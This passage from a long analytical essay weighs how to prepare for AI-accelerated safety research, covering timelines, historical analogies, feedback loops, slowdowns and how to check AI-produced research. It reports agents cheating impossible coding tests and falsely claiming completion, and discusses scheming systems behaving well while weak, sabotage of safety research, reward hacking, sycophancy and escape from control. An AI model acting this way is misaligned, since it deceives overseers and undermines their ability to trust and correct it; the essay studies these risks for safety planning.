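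Some safety researchers accept this criticism and still want to run the experiments. One argued on the forum LessWrong that about 90% of the real work will take place after a company trains its first model capable of catastrophe and before it uses that model internally. Each day of delay during that period might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue, and it might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has today. On this view, those researchers' time will be so scarce that it makes sense to spend months now to save days, or even hours, then.

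The savings would come from rough lessons, such as which of two techniques to try first, and from reusable testing software. Researchers would also learn who is good at what, so a company in a hurry would know whom to ask to attack its safeguards. None of these benefits depends on exact experimental results.

The exchange is more reasonable than it sounds, because one person's work can save time for a whole team. If a researcher spends 60 working days on a tool that saves 30 people two days each, the team saves as many days as the researcher spent. If working time is scarcer during the window than it is now, the exchange is a net gain. However, this assumes that the team would otherwise have had to build the tool by hand. If agents could build it overnight by then, the researcher would have saved the team much less.

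A critic replied that poor experiments can slow people down. An ideal reasoner never expects to lose by getting more evidence, since they can give weak evidence very little weight. Real people tend to give it too much, and a team that starts with confident, wrong beliefs may overlook a fatal problem that a team with no beliefs would have looked for. If the earlier result in the example has a 10% chance of sending the 30 people down a wrong path for 20 days, the expected loss is two days each, which cancels the benefit of the tool. This estimate leaves out the risk of deploying a dangerous system.

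The researcher who had set out the view agreed that this was a problem. In their experience, senior people know to read such results only qualitatively, while junior people take the numbers too seriously and mistake the warnings for ordinary modesty. The critic thought even the senior people were too trusting, because many of these experiments don't measure what their designers think they do. There may therefore be no reason to expect even the qualitative lesson to carry over.

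Neither of them offered data, but researchers could get some by repeating the same comparison on each new generation of models and recording whether the ranking of techniques stays the same. If the better monitor on last year's agents is the worse one on this year's, nobody should rely on the ranking for a system several generations ahead. A stable ranking would be encouraging, though it couldn't show what happens when a model becomes capable enough to deceive its testers. Until such records exist, the reusable software and experience gained from weak-proxy experiments are safer reasons to run them than their findings.

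Some commenters questioned other parts of the view. One thought particularly good research today was worth as much, hour for hour, as work done during the window. Another said theory was a further step removed from the problem and deserved at least as much suspicion as experiments. A third doubted that the window would have a clear start. A company that gradually swaps models and tools in and out of a larger system may only work out much later when the whole system became dangerous, so a team that saves its effort for the start of the window may miss it.

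### Szilárd and Asilomar

Past attempts to plan for a dangerous technology are the closest thing to a test of these arguments. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists the features that make AI safety work look unpromising to sceptics: the danger is new and hard to predict, respected scientists are mostly unconcerned, the solution is useful for little else, feedback is scarce, and the work starts fifteen years or more ahead. Few successful efforts seem to have these features, which could mean that such efforts usually fail or that people rarely try them.

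The case of the physicist Leó Szilárd fits reasonably well. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. Katja Grace studied him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, noting that nobody had vetted them separately. Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. It is unclear whether he meant the patent to keep the technology secret or to interest the military, but it did neither.

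Szilard also could not foresee how a nuclear chain reaction would work. British physicists thought his proposal unworkable, and Weart confirms in *Scientists with a secret* that they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. Nobody discovered uranium fission until the end of 1938, so although he had identified the right danger, his technical work before then pursued the wrong mechanisms.

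His plan for cooperation lasted better. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". In 1939 he and his friends proposed almost the same scheme, adding that journals would receive papers but delay printing them, so that authors could still prove who was first. The scheme didn't depend on how a chain reaction worked, so the discovery of fission didn't make it obsolete.

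The scheme failed that spring because the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie would not join. His group published its results on how many neutrons fission releases, which led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. According to Weart, the French believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and knew the scheme only as the project of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia University physics group. They might have taken it more seriously if Enrico Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them. So four years of warning had given Szilárd a usable plan but not the backing of more influential physicists.

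The benefits are hard to measure. According to MIRI, Szilárd got many sensitive results withheld and probably slowed the German bomb project in expectation, but the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. He and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt's government set up a committee, but it doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

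The Asilomar conference of 1975 is a better example for Hanson. Three years earlier, Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria but decided against it after a colleague objected. When a new method made such combinations easy, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and everyone complied. The conference then replaced the halt with safety guidelines.

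Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that the organisers were dealing with experiments people already wanted to do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique behind the experiments many years ahead. The scientists waited for a concrete problem and responded within about three years. Accidental dangers from the research turned out to be almost non-existent. The most lasting benefit was better laboratory safety in general, which would have been worth having anyway.

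But the conference isn't evidence that a late response would have coped with a severe danger. Grace imagines organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions halve the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. The biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. Their field was small, and one public funder paid for most of the research and could insist on the guidelines. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such a voluntary agreement harder today.

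Two cases can't establish how often early planning works. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map. That history can still suggest where to look for trouble. In both cases, technical precautions against a particular danger had little lasting value, while arrangements among people and general good practice were useful even when the technical predictions were wrong.

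### What to do without knowing the date

In *Broad timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates. He compares an official who picks whichever date is convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The official can't wait for certainty either, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way, when only crude responses remain.

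Ord illustrates the problem with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent proponent of short timelines. It implies a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term. The chance is 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A safety group that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong period.

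One response is to prefer work that helps in many of these futures. Training people to judge AI research could be useful in 2028 or 2035, while a monitor built around the quirks of this year's agents probably won't be. But work that helps in many futures may help less in a particular one than work designed for it. Suppose the training is worth 4 units of benefit whenever AI arrives, and the monitor is worth 10 if AI arrives this term and 1 otherwise. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the monitor has an expected value of 3.5, so the training is better. If the monitor were worth 15 this term, its expected value would be 4.9, making it the better choice even though it would be nearly useless in most futures.

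For this reason, a group can do better than if each member chose the safest project. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the July interview, lists among the common mistakes choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact. Ord would have some people specialise in AI arriving early and others in it arriving late, so that together they cover both. He thinks governments do too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI arriving sooner.

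It also helps to avoid choices that are hard to reverse. Ord's proposed ban on unreadable AI reasoning would prevent one such choice. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable can still stop monitoring it later, whereas a company that has rebuilt its research around unreadable models can't easily go back. A safety team can also write its testing software to work with any developer's models, in case a different company is leading by 2030. This usually takes extra work, so it makes most sense for tools the team expects to keep for years.

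Work that can wait still needs a trigger, an event that people agree in advance will start it. Szilárd's attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939 shows how a vague trigger can fail. In February he wrote to Joliot-Curie that he might cable some weeks later if the Columbia physicists decided secrecy was necessary. He gave no date and didn't say what to do in the meantime. As Weart describes, no cable came, the French assumed Szilárd had dropped the idea, and they published their first evidence that fission releases neutrons.

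A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for preparation. Suppose a company needs two months to approve a team for checking AI-made research and nine months to recruit and train it. Measurements of AI progress may also be late. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, about four months after the July models that METR thought might already have crossed it. With a similar delay, the company would need a trigger that occurs at least 15 months before it needs the team. If nobody can name an event likely to come that early, the company should start recruiting now. For a test that agents could write in a week, the company can wait for a much later sign.

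## How long the window will last, and what is automated first

How late a company can leave its preparations also depends on how long the window lasts. Suppose a safety team needs four months to connect agents to its test environments, settle who signs off on results and secure computing power. A team that hasn't done this in advance loses the first four months of the window. If the window lasts three months, that team gets nothing done. In a six-month window, preparing in advance triples the useful time, from two months to six. It adds 50% in a 12-month window and about 3% in a ten-year window.

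There may be no window, because AI might go from being little help to being uncontrollable within days or weeks. In that case, preparing AI to help would be wasted effort, and only direct research finished beforehand or a delay that creates a window would help. A long window favours adaptation, because people could build their tools around real systems and still have time to rebuild the ones that don't work. Preparation is most valuable when the window is only somewhat longer than the time it takes to get started.

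How much safety research can achieve in the window depends on the window's length, how much AI speeds up the work, and how much of the AI labour goes to safety. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people might put only 100 of them on safety. She thinks the plan is more likely to fail for this reason than because alignment turns out to be too hard. Raising the number from 100 to 1,000 would add as much safety labour as stretching a one-year window to ten years. The extra years would be worth more, because some research has to happen in sequence, but they would also be far harder to get.

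### Estimates of its length

In the same October 2025 interview, Cotra said that if nobody deliberately slows down, it might take about 12 months to get from automated AI research to a superintelligence that nobody can control. She reasons that once AI does the research, AI progress that would otherwise take ten, twenty or thirty years might take one or two years, or even six months. The 12-month estimate is her judgement and isn't derived from a model.

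She says the plan will work only if people can notice the window approaching and it lasts at least six months or a year without a drastic slowdown. Her own estimate only just meets that requirement, and she thinks 12 months is not enough time to get everything in order.

Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, measures the time available in research instead of months. He assumes that a company builds AI that beats top human experts at virtually all remote work within four years, and asks how much extra safety research weaker AI systems could do before then. His optimistic answer is one year in which AI triples the pace of research and another in which it multiplies the pace by ten. That makes 13 years of research in two. He then takes off half, because companies will be slow to put the AI to use, because precautions will slow it down, and because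 safety and security work is hard to speed up. This leaves about six extra years of research. (The two calendar years would have passed anyway, so the gain is really nearer five.)

Most of the total comes from the year at ten times the normal pace. If that phase lasted only six months, the total would fall from six years to about four. Avoiding the losses altogether would add as much research as doubling the length of both phases. Some of these losses come from slow organisations and missing tools, which people can work on in advance.

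Greenblatt made the calculation to see whether a company could show that its AI carried an existential risk of no more than 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance of that below 20% on this timetable, even with the extra research, partly because the company would also have to show that the tenfold systems hadn't sabotaged the research it was relying on.

The two estimates cover different periods. Greenblatt's two years end when AI overtakes the top experts. Cotra's 12 months begin when AI has automated AI research, which would probably happen late in Greenblatt's two years or soon after. If both are roughly right, useful AI labour becomes available a year or more before Cotra's 12 months begin, but most of it arrives near the end.

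### Which research speeds up first

A year of fast AI research helps little if the AI is good at making AI more capable but bad at making it safe. In a 2026 forecast on the Alignment Forum, one safety researcher tried to work out which kind of research AI is likely to speed up first. The researcher imagined two scenarios for the early 2030s. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but alignment research only in 2032, so a decade's worth of new capabilities arrives before anyone knows how to control them. In the other, safety research speeds up first and people solve the main problems in time.

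The forecaster picked five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that should make it easier to speed up. The scores combine the forecaster's own judgement with ratings from three AI models, and the forecaster's judgement counts for more. Each factor also has a weight. These are the averages for the two groups:

| Factor (a high score means easier to speed up) | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
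|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether something worked | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
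| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The forecaster concluded that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before most safety research does, because capabilities researchers can usually measure whether they have made progress, and more of their work is engineering. Safety research's main advantage is that it needs less computing power, so extra labour speeds it up more.

Feedback and computing power have equal weights and almost cancel out, so the smaller factors determine the order. Removing the feedback factor would make the two groups nearly equal, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities, while removing the sabotage factor would still leave capabilities well ahead. The result therefore depends much more on safety research being hard to measure than on possible sabotage by AI systems.

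The forecaster spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers not to rely on it heavily, since the conclusion is sensitive to uncertain weights. The method doesn't show how long one kind of research will stay ahead of another, because a difference of 1.2 points might mean three months or three years. The forecaster also accepts that better AI could speed up every area at nearly the same time.

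One reader thought the forecast put too much weight on AI systems scheming against their developers, since nobody knows whether the first capable systems will scheme. The forecaster correctly replied that the predicted order is the same when calculated without this factor.

The same reader argued more convincingly that progress will take longer to measure as AI improves. If AI systems can already do most tasks that take a week, researchers would have to watch a new version attempt even longer tasks to find out whether it is better, so every experiment would get slower. Capabilities researchers will therefore need quick substitutes for the real test, as safety researchers always have. The most direct test of whether an AI would seize power is to give it the chance, and nobody can run that test. On this view, capabilities researchers will lose some of the clear feedback they get today. The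 objection doesn't apply to making training cheaper, where researchers hold the capability constant, or to the first stage of training a language model, where they already have a good quick measure.

Another reader pointed out that some research benefits from a large quantity of mediocre work. A thousand clumsy attempts to hide a security hole are useful for testing a monitor, even if none would fool an expert, but mediocre ideas for training a model are worth very little however many there are. The forecaster agreed and thought quantity would help research on monitoring and controlling AI, and tests of dangerous capabilities.

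Those two areas already had the highest scores in the safety group, 5.8 and 5.9, ahead of improvements to the first stage of training at 5.4. Alignment theory scored lowest of all ten areas, at 4.0. The differences within safety research are larger than the difference between the two averages, so a funder should focus more on which parts of safety research are automated second than on whether the field as a whole is. AI agents may be running thousands of monitoring experiments while people still have to work out alignment theory themselves.

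Cotra similarly said that the people she knew who were getting big speed-ups from AI were safety researchers whose work looks like ordinary machine learning. AI helped much less with her own work, which was mostly unusual strategic questions and decisions about grants. She expects policy design and moral philosophy to lag too. In the worst order she describes, AI becomes brilliant at AI research and nothing else. People might then know for six months or a year that superintelligence was coming and have no AI that could help them prepare. 80,000 Hours' interviewer pointed out that such a narrow system wouldn't be very dangerous in itself. But it could find the design for a more general one, which might then improve very fast.

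A partial remedy is for a company to use AI that is good at AI research to train a better safety researcher, since such AI can also improve AI systems' weaker skills. This would take some of the time in the window, and the company would have to want to do it.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Estimating the window at about a year means assuming that faster AI research leads to still faster AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee this acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

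In their simplest version, progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, e is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%.

Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so they set r to 1. They set c to 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise with computing power. The remaining term must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.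 They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them.

Suppose somebody improves algorithms by 10%. On these figures, AI gains about 0.6 points on the index, research becomes almost 6% more productive, and algorithms eventually improve by almost another 6%. The next round adds about 3%, and later rounds keep shrinking, so the total improvement levels off at roughly 25%. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, each round would be about as large as the last.

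A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still more than double the effect of outside improvements. So neither METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled nor the company's own declaration in November shows that the process has become self-sustaining.

The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast algorithms improve that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on which stages of training they include. At the highest estimate, with everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the present 9%. If research effort has lately been growing faster than algorithms improve, the threshold would be higher than 15%. This is plausible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.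 The 9% also seems to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon even if it isn't now.

Even then, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls only by about half, because the other process still needs as much as before. The paper calls such episodes "growth spurts". They can also end because a method is close to its limit. For example, software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only become twice as efficient. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress. By one estimate the paper cites, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

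These results are better evidence about the years before full automation than about what comes after it. The 9% is for AI that helps human researchers, who still do the parts it can't do. Cotra's 12 months start once AI can do those parts too, and the loop could then be much stronger. The limits on computing power and data would remain, and they are the better reasons for expecting the window to last longer than a year.

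In the July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave a different reason to expect slower progress. He thinks the pace depends a lot on whether better AI comes from many small adjustments or from rare creative ideas, such as the idea of building intelligence out of many simple connected units. Current models may be able to make the adjustments, but they haven't shown that they can come up with such ideas.

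He also compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate. The superintelligence might be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still lack the experience to run Apple. He thinks it would need six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten this by pooling their experience, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

This delay would give society more time to adjust, but it may not give safety researchers more time, because a system could escape human control without knowing how to run a large company. Inexperience might also limit the AI's safety research, particularly where good judgement comes from years of seeing which results hold up. The people in charge would still think and learn at the same speed. Ord notes that a researcher who hands over a four-hour task misses what they would have learned by doing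 it, and that the thinking people do in their sleep and during breaks takes as long as ever. If AI did ten years of research in one year, people would gain only one year's worth of understanding.

This evidence makes a window of days or weeks look unlikely and Cotra's 12 months look somewhat short. Ignoring the possibility of a 12-month window would still be risky, because the paper's threshold could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and Ord finds an explosive acceleration credible. A group that needs more than a few months to get started still has good reason to prepare.

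### Whether anyone would notice the window

All this assumes that there will be a distinct window, which some people doubt. AI already saves safety researchers time, and it will probably become useful for monitoring experiments long before it is useful for alignment theory. A company could be well into the window for one kind of research before the window for another has opened. If progress comes in spurts, the window could also seem to open several times before it does.

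Cotra partly agrees. She doesn't think crunch time is completely special, and she says people shouldn't wait for it before using AI on safety. She expects it mainly to be the time when many tasks that were hard to automate become easier to automate.

Benchmarks probably won't provide a clear signal, because models reach the top score on each one and researchers then write a harder one. Cotra would rather know what fraction of a company's code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, because that shows how much the company relies on AI as well as how capable the AI is. The clearest sign would be researchers inside a company making discoveries faster than before. But by then much of the warning time would be gone, and a company with a big lead might keep the speedup secret. She wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not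 they have released a new model.

Outsiders can't yet follow the feedback loop closely either. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. They suggest gathering easier evidence, for example by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

A planner can also rely less on spotting the right moment by shifting resources gradually. Cotra wants companies to steadily raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety as AI improves, since large organisations are bad at sudden changes. She wants foundations to do the same with their grants. If a foundation expects crunch time in six years, it can check each year whether its spending on AI labour is rising fast enough to be a large part of the total by then. If its date were wrong by a year, only some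 of its spending would be in the wrong place.

A gradual schedule works better for the start of the window than for its end. Starting too early wastes some money, but a team that doesn't realise AI has become uncontrollable may keep trusting research it shouldn't. A gradual schedule doesn't prevent this, so companies still need to set a limit in advance and leave themselves time to act on it.

### Slowing down to make it longer

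If the window is likely to be short, one answer is to lengthen it. Cotra would like the step from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take ten or twenty years instead of one. To slow down, a company could put only some of its AI labour into making better AI and the rest into safety. She prefers moving forward slowly to a full stop followed by a jump. Slightly better AI might be much more useful, for example in defending against biological weapons, while still being controllable.

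The researcher who forecast the order of automation suggests a smaller step: a company could let its safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone used it to improve capabilities. This wouldn't delay a model's release by much, and it would help most if safety research speeds up later than capabilities research.

A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. In January 2025, Greenblatt predicted that companies would delay only briefly for safety reasons, because showing that the risk was very low would require a pause of years, which would ruin them as competitors. He also thought the more responsible companies often shouldn't pause, because they could use their stronger AI to reduce the danger from everyone else's. Anthropic's planned delay of at least six weeks fits his prediction.

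A six-week delay produces more safety research if it comes later in the window, when research is moving faster. Greenblatt calculates that, with half the benefit lost, six weeks produce about two months of safety research at three times the normal pace and about seven months at ten times the pace. So a company that can delay only once should probably do so late in the window, provided it can tell how late it is and still has enough of a lead. The current models also have to keep working on safety during the delay, because if they work on improving their successors instead, the company has only postponed a training run.

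Longer delays need an agreement or a law. Cotra expects that a contract between companies to use half their computing power for safety would conflict with antitrust law. A government could require this instead, but regulators would then have to decide what counts as safety research. They would need much more technical knowledge than governments have now, because the same agents can run sabotage experiments and capabilities experiments on the same day.

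Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because people expect a pause to end by itself, whereas under a moratorium somebody has to make the case for starting again. In the interview with Wiblin, he acknowledged that a moratorium could backfire. Many developers might gather just below the limit, ready to race once it was lifted, and computing power could pile up in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued through a two-year stop, developers would restart with about eleven times as much computing power, and the window that followed could be shorter than the one they had postponed. To limit this buildup, Ord proposes restricting the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. A long moratorium might also discourage investment in computing power.

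Countries would need a way to check that others were keeping to the agreement. Ord mentions chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power. He thinks many people dismiss the problem after less than a day's thought. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of nuclear bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could see them. That idea took years of thought and a change in what governments were willing to consider. If slowing AI down needs a similar idea, starting to look for it during a 12-month window would leave little time to find it.

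## Whether safety research done by AI can be checked

A longer window and more AI labour only help if people can tell which research is sound. Suppose agents produce 200 studies of monitoring, and 40 contain a serious flaw, such as counting security holes that can't be exploited. If reviewers can find the 40, the company has 160 sound studies. If they can't, and the company bases a decision on five studies picked at random, the chance that all five are sound is about one in three. Having agents write 2,000 studies with the same share of flawed ones wouldn't change that chance.

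People may need more time to learn how to check AI's safety research than they will have once AI can do it. They would have to recruit reviewers, test them on work with known flaws, and change the review method when reviewers miss the flaws. How much of this work to start now depends on how much safety research people can already check, and on whether the rest will get easier to check as AI improves.

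### Judging the work or judging the worker

Carlsmith gives two reasons why checking matters for automation. Developers can train an AI system directly on reviewers' verdicts, and even without such training, they can use the verdicts to compare successive versions and keep the better ones. Both methods go wrong if the verdicts are wrong. The system may learn to tell reviewers what they like to hear (sycophancy) or to cheat its way to a good mark (reward hacking), or the reviewers may not know how to judge its work.

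He separates judging an output from judging the process behind it. A reader could check a string theory textbook by working through the equations, or by asking who wrote it and who reviewed it. Most checking combines the two. A manager reviewing code might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose. The manager can still rely on the review if there is good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

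Researchers can easily get evidence about how a colleague's work was done, because they mostly know who is trying to get things right. They have much less of this evidence about AI systems, so a review that is good enough for a colleague's paper may not be good enough for the same paper from an AI agent.

AI can help with both kinds of judgement. To judge outputs, people can use scalable oversight methods, such as having AI systems split a hard claim into smaller ones or having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that these methods work at every level of difficulty, since a large team of untrained crowd workers would probably still fail to assess a new result in string theory, however finely it was divided. To judge the process, researchers can train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and treat the result as evidence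 about how it does at difficulty 3, which they can't mark. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception. Carlsmith only needs these methods to work for research at the level of top human experts.

Checking the research would be harder if the AI system aimed to make it fail, since the system could do well on the problems people can grade and badly on the rest, or hold back its best work. Evidence about the process would then count for little, and the check on the output would have to be enough on its own.

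### Research that experiments can settle, and research that they can't

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, which may have little to do with how hard it is to produce. People can judge some research by a measurement, such as how much a new training method improves the accuracy of a model's predictions. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data, and further experiments or mathematical proofs gradually resolve their disagreements. In conceptual research, people can only judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

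The monitoring experiment involves all three kinds of judgement. The catch rate is a number. Testing whether the scattered security holes worked is normal science, and an agent could do it by trying to exploit them. Whether the catch rate is any guide to how often a much cleverer agent would be caught is a conceptual question, at least until that agent exists.

He is fairly optimistic about automating normal science. Biologists and physicists have a good record of telling sound work from unsound, and experiments on AI models run faster than most of theirs. Companies also want AI to cure diseases and speed up their own capabilities research, so they will spend heavily on the same checking problems. But a company may not get a second chance after a mistaken safety assessment, as it does after a failed training run. Improvements in checking could also come late if companies automate capabilities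 research first and turn to biology only near the end of the window.

He worries most about conceptual research. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in philosophy, futurism and politics, and alignment researchers still disagree about which work in their field is good.

He proposes using research that people can check to get better at checking research that they can't. Once agents can do experimental safety work, they can run many trials of checking methods on questions with known answers. An experimenter could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure whether a debate between AI systems helps those readers find them. Physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce a recent result with the help of an AI that never saw that result in training. AI systems could forecast events that happened after their training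 data ends.

If this works, a good deal of the research on checking can wait for cheap AI labour. The weak point is that a method tested on questions with known answers may not work on questions without them. Carlsmith admits that the trials are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, but replies that analytic philosophers largely agree about what counts as a strong objection, even when they disagree about the conclusion. That agreement is of limited help, because a method can help readers recognise well-made arguments without helping them judge whether the conclusions are true.

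He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. But deciding whether it is safe to use means combining many pieces of evidence into one judgement, which he considers partly conceptual work.

### How honest AI researchers could reach a wrong assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this combined judgement could fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. They start from a version of Leike's plan, in which each AI system helps to align the next. At each step, the AI and human researchers produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. If the probability is low enough, the company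 deploys the system.

Writing the assessment involves tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The lack of a clear test isn't dangerous by itself, because people can judge some of these tasks reliably. They recognise buses in photographs, for example, even though it is hard to say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. But they have no record of reliably judging what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a far more capable one. Researchers can only measure substitutes for how the new system would behave in use, such as its honesty in tests, and then judge how relevant the results are.

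Agents trained on human verdicts about such tasks also learn the flaws in those verdicts, so they make mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why these mistakes would be harder to catch than a human researcher's. Training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would let the model know it is being tested. Reviewers may hurry because there is so much work to check, and agents may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

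Papers written by copies of one model also tend to contain the same errors, because the copies share the same training. Suppose people start with even odds that a new system is scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which was certain if the system is safe and had a 50% chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results would have been reassuring either way. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it there. More work would help only if it tested the theory. The numbers are only illustrative, but an assessment can be far too confident for this reason even when every paper in it is accurate.

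Scientists in other fields make such mistakes and usually recover from them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because they may discover the error only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

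If AI improves gradually, as Hanson expects, people might notice such errors in systems too weak to do much harm. But a scheming system has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so months of trouble-free use may not expose the errors.

Current AI agents sometimes fake success when they can't achieve it, which supports part of the argument. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and their claim that reviewers will miss the important ones is a prediction.

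They consider two ways of training agents to do these tasks well. One is to train on something easier to mark and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it could then design good new ones. But people who can't mark the new designs can't confirm that the skill has carried over, and an agent that learned from poor honesty tests may have learned little about honesty. People would need a theory of how training carries over that is good enough to predict the result.

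The other way is scalable oversight. Splitting up an assessment still leaves people with some pieces that need judgement, such as how much weight to give one experiment. Splitting could help if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, though nobody knows how often that is true. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the pieces when their errors coincide.

Bowkis and colleagues are pessimistic, but they want researchers to run much the same experiments as Carlsmith does. They suggest testing checking methods on tasks that only experts can mark, or on finished research too recent for a model to have seen. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions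 from them. Reviewers would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

A blog post, *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, proposes the simpler test of giving safety researchers faulty AI output without warning and counting how many flaws they catch. People who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to find subtle ones. The post warns that early successes could make people complacent about handing research over to AI. It also acknowledges that the test mostly doesn't work in its current form.

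### Ten problems with the tests already in place

The most detailed evidence that agents can do easily checked safety research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

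Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and see its score before trying again. The score, based on three to five public benchmarks, measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. A method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluation also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

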